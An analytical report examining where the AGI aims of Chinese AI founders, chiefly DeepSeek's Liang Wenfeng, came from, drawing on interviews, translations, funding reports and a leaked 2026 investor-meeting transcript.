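# The AGI aims of Chinese AI company founders and where they came from

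## The companies, the Chinese word for AGI, and the possible explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have long described it as their goal. Several founders of Chinese AI companies have also said publicly that their companies exist to pursue it: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, and Tang Jie and Zhang Peng of Zhipu.

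It is not obvious where the founders got the idea of pursuing AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds it puzzling that Chinese policymakers mostly treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, while the heads of the country's leading private AI companies talk about AGI openly and often. If the founders had simply taken their aims from the government, they would probably talk about AI more as policymakers do.

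### The three companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had built that trades using mathematical models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost and set off a fall in technology shares. Its V4 series followed in 2026. High-Flyer was at first its only backer, but by October 2026 DeepSeek was raising around $15 billion. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes this as one of China's largest financing rounds. *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, published that month by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), reports a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion), with the state providing 27 percent of the new money.

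Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta and taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-founded Moonshot AI in early 2023. The company makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is open-weight, so anyone may download those numbers and run the model. According to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), Moonshot ranked K3 above every rival at the time except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Investors then valued the company at $35 billion. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the figure in Singapore dollars, reports that Moonshot was already sounding out backers at a $50 billion valuation ahead of a Hong Kong listing. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon",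 after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. Yang says the English name refers to a moonshot at AGI.

Zhipu is older, founded in 2019 by Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua, and colleagues from the university. Zhang Peng is its chief executive. The company uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its models are called GLM, and TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) covers the November 2026 release. In January 2026 Zhipu became the world's first developer of large language models to list on a stock exchange. According to *市值暴涨10倍后，“大模型第一股”又憋了个大招* (2026), a report published on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网), Zhipu's market value reached $137 billion after the GLM-5.2 release that June and had dropped to about $80 billion by August, still ten times its value at listing. Its annual recurring revenue was $1 billion in July, according to the same report.

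### AGI, ASI and scaling laws

The term AGI came into common use in the early 2000s. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* defines it by contrast with narrow AI. A system trained to translate, or to play one game, may do that well but be unable to apply anything it has learned to another task. An AGI could learn new skills efficiently and apply its knowledge across fields. Most definitions also compare AGI with human ability. For example, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cite one that requires the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all such tasks.

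People use these words for different levels of capability, sometimes within one company, so a founder's use of "AGI" does not by itself show how capable a machine he has in mind. The newsletter ChinaTalk quotes Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, as saying in early 2025 that AGI would be able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. In a speech that autumn, which Chan translates, Wu instead described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. He placed ASI beyond it, as a system that surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself.

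Much of the confidence that AGI is within reach rests on scaling laws, which describe how language models' prediction error falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data with more computation. The simplest form is a power law, L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the error on text the model has not seen, C is the amount of computation used in training, and α is a small positive number. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−α), so developers can use small training runs to roughly estimate the error of a much larger one.

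The formula covers only prediction error, so the belief that enough scaling will produce AGI goes beyond it. Chan finds this belief strongest among American technology leaders and notes that Chinese leaders avoid the very short timelines heard in the United States, even when they name AGI as the goal.

### The double meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng*

The Chinese phrase often translated as AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". Because *tongyong* comes before the whole of "artificial intelligence", the phrase reads most naturally as "general AI". It can mean a machine with human-level general intelligence, or just AI that is useful for many tasks. Hannas and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the phrase fits a search for more broadly capable AI,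 which might fall short of, match or exceed human ability. A variant, 人工通用智能, copies the English word order, but few writers use it.

A January 2025 interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, illustrates this problem. A state-run financial news site conducted the interview, and CSET published an English version, *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025). The translator chose "general purpose AI" and explained in a footnote that Chinese writers who use the phrase usually mean a broadly capable form of AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. But Zhu requires such a system to handle an unlimited range of tasks, work out for itself what needs doing, and make decisions driven by values, which is a more demanding standard than broad capability. "AGI" in the headline would also have misled readers, since Zhu rejects the view that big data, big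 compute and large models add up to general AI.

Official documents raise the same problem, and the answer may have changed over time. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the modest reading of the phrase was safe when Beijing used it in 2017, but is no longer safe for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026.

This doubt doesn't apply to Liang, who said "我们目的地是AGI" ("our destination is AGI") in a 2024 interview. He used the English abbreviation in a Chinese sentence, and it does not have the second, weaker meaning. Zhang Peng has also used it, in a podcast that Chan transcribes. When a founder's statement circulates only in English, "AGI" may be the translator's choice, so it needs to be checked against the Chinese before anyone relies on it.

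### Four explanations

There are four main candidates for where the aim came from.

- Chinese research culture. Universities, state institutes and company laboratories in China were already working towards general AI before the chatbot boom, and the founders took the aim from teachers and colleagues.
- The example of OpenAI. The founders watched a fairly small American laboratory declare AGI its mission and then produce startling results, and they copied the mission along with the method.
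- Western ideas about AI risk. The writers who warned from the early 2000s onwards that superintelligence could be catastrophic also argued that it was possible and would matter more than almost anything else. A reader could take up the second argument and leave the warning behind.
- Incentives at home. Talk of AGI may please officials, draw investors and help a young company recruit researchers who have better-paid offers elsewhere.

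All four explanations can be partly true, and they overlap. OpenAI grew partly out of worries about AI risk, so a founder who copied OpenAI took on some of those ideas second-hand, perhaps without reading the people who first had them. A Tsinghua laboratory in 2021 was part of a Chinese research culture, and its members were also studying OpenAI's papers. A founder can also profit from a belief and hold it sincerely. Qian thinks Chinese AI figures speak about AGI for mixed reasons, including commercial positioning and alignment with state rhetoric, but doubts that coordinated messaging can explain how far founders, academics and state-linked scientists agree on what AGI would require. So it makes more sense to ask how much each explanation applies to each founder than to look for a single explanation.

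A founder's aim can also have a different origin from the words used to describe it. Someone who had wanted to build a thinking machine since university might have started calling it "AGI" in 2023 because everyone else had, taking the vocabulary from OpenAI but not the aim. Another founder might take an American company's goal and present it in the language of national self-reliance. People on both sides of the debate about Chinese "AGI ambitions" often mistake evidence of where the words came from for proof of where the aim came from.

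### Evidence that would separate them

The date when a founder first stated the aim of building AGI is the hardest evidence to dispute. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples without retraining. Specialists noticed it, but most of the general public did not. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached the general public, including investors and officials. A founder who stated the aim before GPT-3 probably got it from research culture or older Western writing. One who first stated it between the two releases probably followed the technical literature and may have been imitating OpenAI, but was not chasing the ChatGPT boom. If the first statement came after ChatGPT's release, any of the explanations is possible.

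DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, so their founding dates prove little, and the useful evidence is what Liang and Yang said or did earlier. Zhipu was founded in 2019, before both releases, but that does not show that AGI was its purpose then. Zhang now says that exploring AGI was the company's original goal, but he is saying this after ChatGPT's release.

Early statements are also affected by the translation problem. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a trillion-parameter language model, with a goal that Hannas and colleagues translate as becoming the world's leading AGI model. The Chinese wording was 通用性的人工智能, which is closer to "AI of a general character". The announcement came well before ChatGPT, which rules out ChatGPT as the cause but not the other explanations. The goal could have been domestic in origin, but since the announcement came a year after GPT-3,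 it could just as well have been a reply to OpenAI.

The influences a founder names are some evidence of where their aims came from, but founders choose whom to credit. Praising OpenAI might reassure an investor in 2023 but look unpatriotic to an official in 2026. An unexpected name, or one that doesn't benefit the founder, should count as stronger evidence than a fashionable one.

The words founders use can show which ideas they have encountered. ChinaTalk quotes Tang Jie using "superalignment", a term OpenAI popularised in 2023 for keeping superintelligent systems under human control. Tang had almost certainly read OpenAI's work or people who had read it, but this does not show that he wanted to build AGI for OpenAI's reasons.

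Conduct is also evidence, especially when it involves a sacrifice. If founders profess the AGI aim mainly to raise money, they should abandon it when it conflicts with making money. Turning down revenue, refusing investors who want quick returns, or keeping researchers on work with no product in sight would all be evidence against the incentives explanation. For a while, even stating the aim carried a risk, since founders who told Chinese investors in 2023 that they were building AGI could expose themselves to ridicule. According to ChinaTalk, Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional" around early 2024 and by February 2025 said that DeepSeek had almost converted him. By October 2026, when DeepSeek was collecting some $15 billion, founders no longer ran that risk.

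A founder's conduct can show that he means what he says about AGI, but not whether he got the idea from a Tsinghua professor or from OpenAI. Even as a test of sincerity it is limited, because much of the work that leads towards AGI makes commercial sense anyway. Only choices that a purely commercial manager would have advised against are strong evidence. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which its Chinese peers widely regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, which many American researchers would call an early step towards AI that improves itself.

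### The sources and their weaknesses

Most of what outsiders know about the founders' aims comes from long interviews in the Chinese press. Journalists have cut and reordered these conversations, and the companies may have seen drafts. Zhang Peng made one of his statements on AGI in an interview just before Zhipu's stock market listing, and Qian concedes that sceptics may dismiss it as hype for that reason.

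English readers then get these texts through translators, who have to choose one meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng* each time it appears. The Zhu article is a translation of a journalist's summary of an interview, so at most the passages in quotation marks are Zhu's own words. Collections of quotations are even less reliable. ChinaTalk uses striking lines from Liang, Tang and Yang to support one side of a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", without the questions that prompted them. Such collections are useful mainly for finding the originals.

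Company letters, such as the one Tang wrote in 2026, do not pass through a journalist. But a letter to staff is still meant to motivate people, and the head of a listed company has to assume that shareholders will read it too. Such a letter is good evidence of what the leadership wants employees to believe the company is for, but much weaker evidence of how the leadership came to want that.

The leaked transcript records a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors. He was not addressing the public, so he was less likely to be performing for the press, though he did want his listeners' money. But whoever leaked the text could have shortened it, tidied it or got parts of it wrong. Jiang (2026) gives the gist some support, reporting in June in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors the month before that he remained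 committed to AGI. However, newspaper accounts of a closed meeting can share a source with the leak, and this one does not confirm the exact wording.

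## DeepSeek: what Liang Wenfeng said in 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks to journalists, but he set out his early reasons for pursuing AGI in two long interviews with Waves (暗涌), an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The first appeared in May 2023, the month High-Flyer gave DeepSeek its name, and was his first public interview in more than ten years in business. The second appeared in July 2024, soon after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. The journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽) wrote up both. She clearly admired Liang, but she kept asking him about money, and his answers are some of the most useful evidence of what he wanted.

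### The 2023 interview: AGI, language and curiosity

High-Flyer had announced the venture in April 2023. Baptista of Reuters reports that the fund promised to "explore the essence of AGI" and to work on AI that benefits all of humanity. Rumours soon spread that it planned to use AGI to trade shares. *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023) reports that the fund's managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, flatly denied this, writing that AGI was "much more useful and valuable" than that.

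A month later Yu asked Liang whether DeepSeek would train a general model or one for a field such as finance. The English translation of Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, gives his answer as "we're going to do AGI". In Chinese he said 我们要做的是通用人工智能，也就是AGI ("what we want to do is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, that is, AGI"). By adding "that is, AGI", he made clear which meaning of the Chinese phrase he intended. Later in the text, "AGI" appears in brackets after 类人的人工智能, "human-like AI", and Yu's introduction describes the company's goal as AI at a truly human level. So the standard was human ability, though Liang never said how to tell whether a machine had met it.

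Liang gave two kinds of reason for the aim, one of which was about the people involved. Many of High-Flyer's core staff came from AI and had tried it on various problems before settling on finance, which was complex enough to interest them. AGI was probably one of the hardest problems left, so for them the question was how to do it, not why. This explains the team's interest in hard problems, but not its choice of AGI in particular.

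The other reason was Liang's conjecture that human intelligence may in essence be language, and human thinking a linguistic process. He suggested that when people believe they are thinking, they may just be weaving words together in their heads. If that is right, human-like AI could emerge from large language models. He thought these models already had some early features of AGI and were probably a necessary step towards it, so DeepSeek would start with language and move on to vision later.

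Even if thought is linguistic, a language model might learn to write text without reproducing the thinking behind it. Such models learn mainly from finished text, which records what people concluded but leaves out much of how they got there. Liang didn't address this objection, but he didn't claim certainty either. In the Chinese he says 可能 ("may") at each step, and he calls the idea a 猜想 ("conjecture") that DeepSeek wanted to test. When Yu asked what excited him most about the project, he said it was finding out whether the conjecture was true.

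Liang most often named curiosity as his motive. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement is also about curiosity and leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity. Liang also told Yu that he wanted AI to be cheap enough for everyone to use and feared that a few companies would monopolise it. He did not suggest in either interview that AGI could be dangerous.

### "No commercial reason"

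Yu suggested to Liang that a company would have to be a little crazy to do research with no limit on spending. Liang replied that anyone who insisted on a commercial reason probably wouldn't find one, "因为划不来" ("because it doesn't pay"). He said that basic research earns a low return, but that DeepSeek wanted to do it and was able to. He compared High-Flyer's spending on chips to a family buying a piano, which makes sense if they can afford it and have people at home who are eager to play. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reprinted both remarks after DeepSeek became famous.

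The admission is less absolute than it looks when quoted alone. Liang also told Yu that he was talking to possible outside funders. He expected little from venture capitalists, many of whom had doubts about research because they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products quickly. High-Flyer had a research budget, and it gave several hundred million yuan a year to charity, some of which he could redirect. He planned to publish most of DeepSeek's results and thought he could combine this with some kind of business. So he had not ruled out investors or revenue. But he chose not to make himself more attractive to investors by promising an early product, which is some evidence that he meant what he said about research.

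Cosmia Nebula's English translation of the interview has errors that affect this point. It gives the cost of entering the field as 50 million yuan, but Yu's Chinese text gives it as 50 million US dollars, roughly seven times as much. It also quotes Liang as saying that High-Flyer has no "so-called 'missions'", which a reader could take as denying any grand purpose. The Chinese word is 任务, "tasks", and Liang was explaining how the fund assesses its staff.

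### High-Flyer's chips

High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Yu cites a report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. When she asked about the fund's foresight, Liang said the collection had grown gradually from a single card. The table compares his round numbers with High-Flyer's published history and the account by Baptista, who reviewed the fund's websites and posts.

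| Year | Liang's figure | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 cards | Trading models ran mainly on ordinary processors until October 2016 (High-Flyer) |
| 2019 | 1,000 cards | The first cluster, Fire-Flyer I, started with 500 GPUs (High-Flyer) and went into operation with 1,100 in 2020 (Baptista) |
| 2021 | 10,000 cards | Fire-Flyer II had around 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan (Baptista) |

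His figures are slightly high for the early years, but the overall growth is real, and it began earlier than some profiles suggest. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) starts the story in 2021, when Liang was buying thousands of Nvidia chips, and describes DeepSeek as a company that began as a hobby.

Liang said curiosity about the limits of AI had driven the buying, and that two events had shaped it. The first came in 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program, beat its rivals by a wide margin and revived research on neural networks. He said it shocked people in the field as ChatGPT later shocked everyone else. Techniques kept changing after that, he said, but progress always came from combining models, data and computing power. The second was GPT-3 in 2020, which he said made it clear that further progress would need a great deal of computing power. Even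 so, he said, most people could not understand why High-Flyer was building Fire-Flyer II in 2021.

A technical paper on the cluster, co-written by Liang, makes the part about GPT-3 look less certain. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain that they designed Fire-Flyer II for deep learning in general. Their examples of models with modest memory needs are image systems and the language model BERT, all with fewer than a billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They chose a cheaper version of the A100 with slower links between chips, which gave about 83 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own servers at 60 percent of the price. Fast links matter most for very large models, which have to be split across many chips. The team had left room for such links and added them once large language models became popular.

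The cluster is therefore good evidence that Liang believed in deep learning and wanted as much computing power as he could get, but weak evidence that he was already planning in 2021 to reach AGI through language models. By his own account, DeepSeek began hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was very popular. Yu reports that Liang was convinced as a student at Zhejiang University, around 2008, that AI would change the world. But that belief is much broader than the aim of building AGI, and she was reporting it 15 years later.

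The chips also had an ordinary use in trading. Liang told Yu that a fund doing only quantitative investment would need just a few cards, and that High-Flyer had done a lot of research beyond it. High-Flyer's own history begins with trading. By the end of 2017 nearly all its strategies used AI models, and training them soon needed more than a single machine. But Fire-Flyer II seems to have gone well beyond what trading required. High-Flyer reports 56.74 million GPU-hours of work on the cluster in one year, 27 percent of which was spare capacity given to research support.

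### Was the fund seeking publicity?

Yu also said that some people thought a hedge fund talking up its AI work was just "blowing bubbles" for its other businesses. Liang answered that the fund had largely stopped raising outside money, so it had little to gain from the attention.

The record mostly supports him. BloombergQuint reported in December 2021 that High-Flyer had stopped taking new money the month before, after a run of poor results. But Wang (2023), in the China Securities Journal article *幻方杀入赛道投资陷泥沼 量化巨头押注赛道引争议*, reports that the firm registered four new funds in July 2022. These tracked popular sectors such as new energy and medicine, which was unusual for a quantitative manager, and two of them had lost money by the following February. Registering a fund does not show that outsiders invested in it, but it fits poorly with the idea that the firm had lost interest in selling funds.

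Liang also answered only part of the charge. A fund can want good publicity to keep its existing clients. High-Flyer managed over 100 billion yuan in 2021 but just over 60 billion by April 2023, so it had reason to worry about its reputation. Publicity could also have helped DeepSeek, which was looking for staff and funders.

High-Flyer's conduct is the strongest evidence against the sceptics. The obvious way to sell a fund through AI would have been to say that the new research would raise its returns, but High-Flyer publicly denied that it would use AGI for trading at all. It had also spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer II well before the chatbot boom. DeepSeek's later fame didn't obviously bring in many new clients either. Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China's quant hedge funds outperform* (2026) reports that the fund managed over 70 billion yuan in January 2026, after returns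 of nearly 57 percent in 2025. Those returns could account for all of the growth since 2023.

Liang gave Yu a test for telling believers in AI from speculators. He said believers were there before the boom and will be there after it, and that they buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts instead of renting for a short time. The test suited Liang, who had already bought 10,000 chips, but it is also reasonable, because anyone who buys chips outright loses more if the technology disappoints.

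### Why DeepSeek redesigned its models

By the second interview, DeepSeek had released V2, which cost users 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Most Chinese companies were then copying the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and building products on it. Yu asked why DeepSeek had changed the model's design instead.

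Liang said that copying Llama was a sensible choice for a company that wanted to make applications. But DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, so it had to find designs that got more capability out of limited resources, as part of the basic research needed to train larger models. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount needed, and it doubled again because their models learned less from the same data. American export controls made the shortage of computing power worse. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money.

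V2's best-known innovation, multi-head latent attention, shows what he had in mind. A language model's attention mechanism uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token. In the standard design, with *n* attention heads that each use keys and values of *d* numbers, this takes 2*nd* numbers per token in every layer of the model. The store grows with the length of the text and can use up a chip's memory. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), earlier remedies cut the number of heads but performed worse than the standard design, while DeepSeek's method needs far less memory and performs better than those remedies.

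DeepSeek's method compresses all of a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, *c*. It computes *c* = *W*↓*h*, where *h* is the model's internal representation of the token and *W*↓ is a matrix, learned in training, that shrinks *h* to a much smaller size. Two other learned matrices turn *c* back into keys and values when the model needs them. The model stores only *c* and a small extra key that records the token's position. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), performance stays comparable to the standard design. Yu puts memory use at 5 to 13 percent of the usual amount.

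The idea came from a young researcher, one of the locally trained staff who built V2. Liang said the researcher had been summarising how attention designs had changed over the years when he suddenly thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea, which took several months to get working. Liang said that researchers could use the training cluster without asking permission, and that managers moved resources to an idea once it showed promise.

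This is only moderate evidence that the company was acting on its AGI aim. A design that cuts memory use also cuts the cost of serving customers, and DeepSeek was selling V2 slightly above cost while larger rivals lowered their prices at a loss. A purely commercial manager would have been pleased with the result but might not have approved the attempt. One AI researcher told Yu that almost nobody had successfully changed the attention design in years, and that most companies would have dropped the idea at the planning stage.

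Some critics doubted that the design explained the low costs. Xinmin Weekly reports that a media outlet asked DeepSeek's own model to write a journalist's question for Liang, and the model produced one about whether the cost advantage really came from cheap chips that High-Flyer had hoarded early. The magazine thought this question summed up most of the controversy around the company. High-Flyer's money and experience certainly helped, but the A100s from 2021 can't fully explain the low costs, since DeepSeek has said that it trained V2 and V3 on other Nvidia chips, the H800 and H20.

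### The timeline and the three bets

Asked when AGI would arrive, Liang said it could take two, five or ten years, but that it would happen "in our lifetimes". Counted from July 2024, that means 2026, 2029 or 2034. It is a loose forecast, and hard to check, because he gave no test for AGI in this interview either. He added that even inside DeepSeek there was no agreed roadmap. The company had, however, placed bets on three directions:

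- mathematics and code
- multimodality, meaning models that handle images and other kinds of input as well as text
- natural language itself

He said most about mathematics and code, which he called a natural testing ground for AGI. Like Go, they form a closed system in which results can be verified. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can learn from the results of millions of games against itself, without a human teacher. Similarly, a computer can test code by running it, or check a mathematical answer against the correct one, so a model can make many attempts and learn from those that succeed.

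ChinaTalk's translation has Liang say that in such systems high levels of intelligence "can be self-taught". The Chinese text from 暗涌Waves is more tentative, since 有可能 means that this *might* be possible. Liang didn't claim that skill learned where answers are easy to check would carry over to work where they aren't, such as running a company or judging an argument. He said that AGI might also require multimodality and learning by taking part in the real human world, and that DeepSeek remained open to every possibility.

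By 2024 Liang had retreated from his 2023 conjecture that thinking is a linguistic process, or at least hedged against it. If the conjecture were true, a model might need little beyond language to become human-like. But in 2024 natural language was one of his three bets, and the only one he gave no reason for.

DeepSeek acted on the bet on mathematics and code. It had released models for both before V2, and it later trained R1 largely by rewarding answers that a program could verify as correct.

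### Originality and imitation

In the 2024 interview, Liang made an argument that does not appear in the first one. Yu asked what larger thing DeepSeek was betting on, given that a technical lead in AI rarely lasts. Liang answered that people often put China one or two years behind the United States, but "真实的gap是原创和模仿之差" ("the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation"). He said China would always be a follower if that didn't change.

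Liang reasoned that technical progress comes from communities that somebody has to build. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had treated Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as something that fell from the sky. They could wait 18 months for better hardware and then make money from applications. Now they were treating scaling laws the same way, although generations of work in a Western-led technical community had produced them. In his view, Nvidia's lead also depended on a community that could see the next generation of technology coming. Chinese chipmakers struggled partly because they got this information second-hand, so someone in China had to work at the frontier. He thought China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, rather than capital.

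Liang was modest about DeepSeek's contribution. He said that V2 was a very ordinary innovation by American standards, and that it surprised Silicon Valley only because a Chinese company had made it. Much of what he told Yu about closing the fourfold efficiency gap is also more about catching up than about originality.

The argument supports doing original research in China, but it applies as much to chip design or biotechnology as to AGI. So it is probably a better explanation of why Liang thought DeepSeek's work mattered for the country than of why he chose AGI. He had already chosen AGI in 2023, without mentioning the national argument. He may have had that argument in mind all along, or developed it after V2 made DeepSeek an example of Chinese innovation.

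He also told Yu in 2024 that research would always come before applications, that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models, and that it had no plans to raise money in the short term. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in 2026, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, reports that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself.

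## DeepSeek: the investor meeting leaked in 2026

In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, Liang Wenfeng spoke online for almost four hours to investors whose funding he was about to accept. A transcript began to circulate in July, but neither he nor the company confirmed it at the time. It covers his route to AGI in much more detail than the interviews of 2023 and 2024.

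### How far to trust the transcript

There is good evidence that the meeting took place. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), dated 22 May, reports that Liang told investors he would put open-source AGI research before commercialisation. In June, Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* cited a source who said Liang had told the meeting that DeepSeek's only interest was in making its models more intelligent. Both reports came out before the leak. After it, 李 and 温's *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), in National Business Daily, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the leaked content. It also reported that the meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes and that Liang spoke for the first two and a half hours.

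Liang's exact wording is much less certain. A Chinese outlet called elsewhere published 52 of his remarks on 22 July, in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, and a PDF of the whole conversation spread through WeChat groups. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the PDF the next day as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”*, warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI tool had tidied it without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not checked it against the recording and cautioned that names and numbers could be wrong.

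Tencent Technology, the news service of Tencent, which was investing in DeepSeek, sorted Liang's remarks by theme into 118 items. 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* reproduces them. The research firm Momentum Works translated some of the questions and answers for its newsletter, The Low Down, and noted that Liang had not confirmed the recording. The versions agree closely, but they probably all come from the same recording, so their agreement does little to corroborate them.

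In one exchange in the translation, an investor mentions a coding agent "catching up to the MILES/office level", and Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is not. "Office" is probably a mishearing of Opus, and "MILES" and "MIS" of Mythos, both Anthropic models. A note from Momentum Works explains MILES as DeepSeek's own training software, but a company doesn't catch up with its own software. If Opus and Mythos are the right names, Liang expected to match Opus but was unsure about Mythos.

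### The roadmap

Liang described progress in AI as a staircase. In the Chinese text that 李 and 温 published, the steps are:

1. Chain of thought, the step for 2025. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as DeepSeek's R1 does.
2. Agents, the step for 2026. The model carries out a task through many actions, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.
3. Continual learning. The model goes on learning after its training ends.
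4. Self-improvement. The model does research and builds its own successor.
5. Embodied AI. Robots do housework and look after old people.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, since agents need chain of thought and chain of thought needs a language model. Natural language, one of Liang's three bets in 2024, was now the first step.

Liang also expected each technique to reach a limit. According to the transcript, he said models using chain of thought had overtaken the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming, but that this had not produced AGI. He thought agents would likewise solve every problem within their reach and still be unable to replace an employee.

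He gave no date for AGI this time. When an investor asked for one, he said Chinese developers might match foreign models within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, but that this would not be AGI. He thought AGI had to at least be able to keep learning.

### Why continual learning comes next

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use information a user gives it, but it starts the next conversation with the same parameters. Liang claimed that AI already does better than humans if people describe a problem clearly and give it the complete context and instructions. But they can hardly ever give it the complete context.

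Liang compared the model with a new employee, who needs about two months to get to know a company. After that, a manager can say "fetch Xiao Wang" and the employee knows who that is. An AI system has to be told Xiao Wang's job, where to find him and what to watch out for. Liang thought a model that could spend two months learning this way could replace anyone. He told the investors that a model without this ability would not deserve to be called the next generation. Until its models could learn this way, DeepSeek could only make them cheaper, faster and somewhat better.

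This makes continual learning the one large ability a model still needs to do everything a person can. But the claim is hard to test. Whenever a model fails at a job, someone can say it lacked context, so the failure never counts against the view that it is already intelligent enough. A model that learned on the job would also have to keep its old skills, but training a neural network on new material often damages what it learned before.

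Liang admitted that neither DeepSeek nor anyone else had found a method for continual learning that worked. He called it a problem rather than a technology, and expected the answer to combine several techniques. In The Low Down's translation, he compares the search to a "lucky dip" that anyone at the company can try, because it needs ideas and very few chips. He also said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which improves current kinds of model. The search for continual learning therefore used few of DeepSeek's resources in May 2026, and is weaker evidence of commitment than the roadmap alone might suggest.

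An investor asked why continual learning should come before general intelligence. Liang answered that a model that could keep learning would greatly speed up DeepSeek's research, and that general intelligence would then be easy. He said building it by hand now would be tiring and require a lot of data and labour.

The transcript may be wrong here. The investor asked whether DeepSeek would "also" build general intelligence, an odd question for a company whose stated goal is AGI. Earlier in the meeting, Liang had made almost the same complaint about building *embodied* intelligence first. The transcription software may therefore have written 通用智能 ("general intelligence") where both men said 具身智能 ("embodied intelligence"). Either way, Liang's reasoning is to solve the problem that makes the later ones easier.

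### DeepSeek as its own first user

For the same reason, Liang said DeepSeek should build its models for itself first. If a new model makes DeepSeek's researchers more productive, they can build the next one sooner, and that one will help them more. He called this the fastest way to AGI and conceded that it sounded odd. A model useful to DeepSeek would probably be useful to other people too, but that came second. He said the models could not yet work on their own, though they were already a great help when working with people.

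It also explains why DeepSeek was concentrating on coding agents, which could improve both its products and its research, according to TechNode's summary of the transcript. A purely commercial company would probably have made the same choice, because programmers pay for such tools. Stronger evidence is that Liang gave medical and financial agents a lower priority, even though investors pointed out that Anthropic was moving into such fields.

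Liang also came closer than in the earlier interviews to saying how anyone would recognise AGI. He said he hopes that, before robots exist, AGI can build the next version of the model. Outsiders could in principle observe this, although a model can do part of the work long before it does all of it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of such a system never came up in the four-hour meeting.

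### A gradual "singularity"

Liang called the stage at which AI builds its own successor a "singularity" (奇点), the usual name for the moment when AI starts to improve itself and progress escapes human control. He then said it wasn't really one, as he expected a long, continuous process and used the word only because earlier forecasters had. When asked whether this meant there was no critical point, he agreed, but added that progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research.

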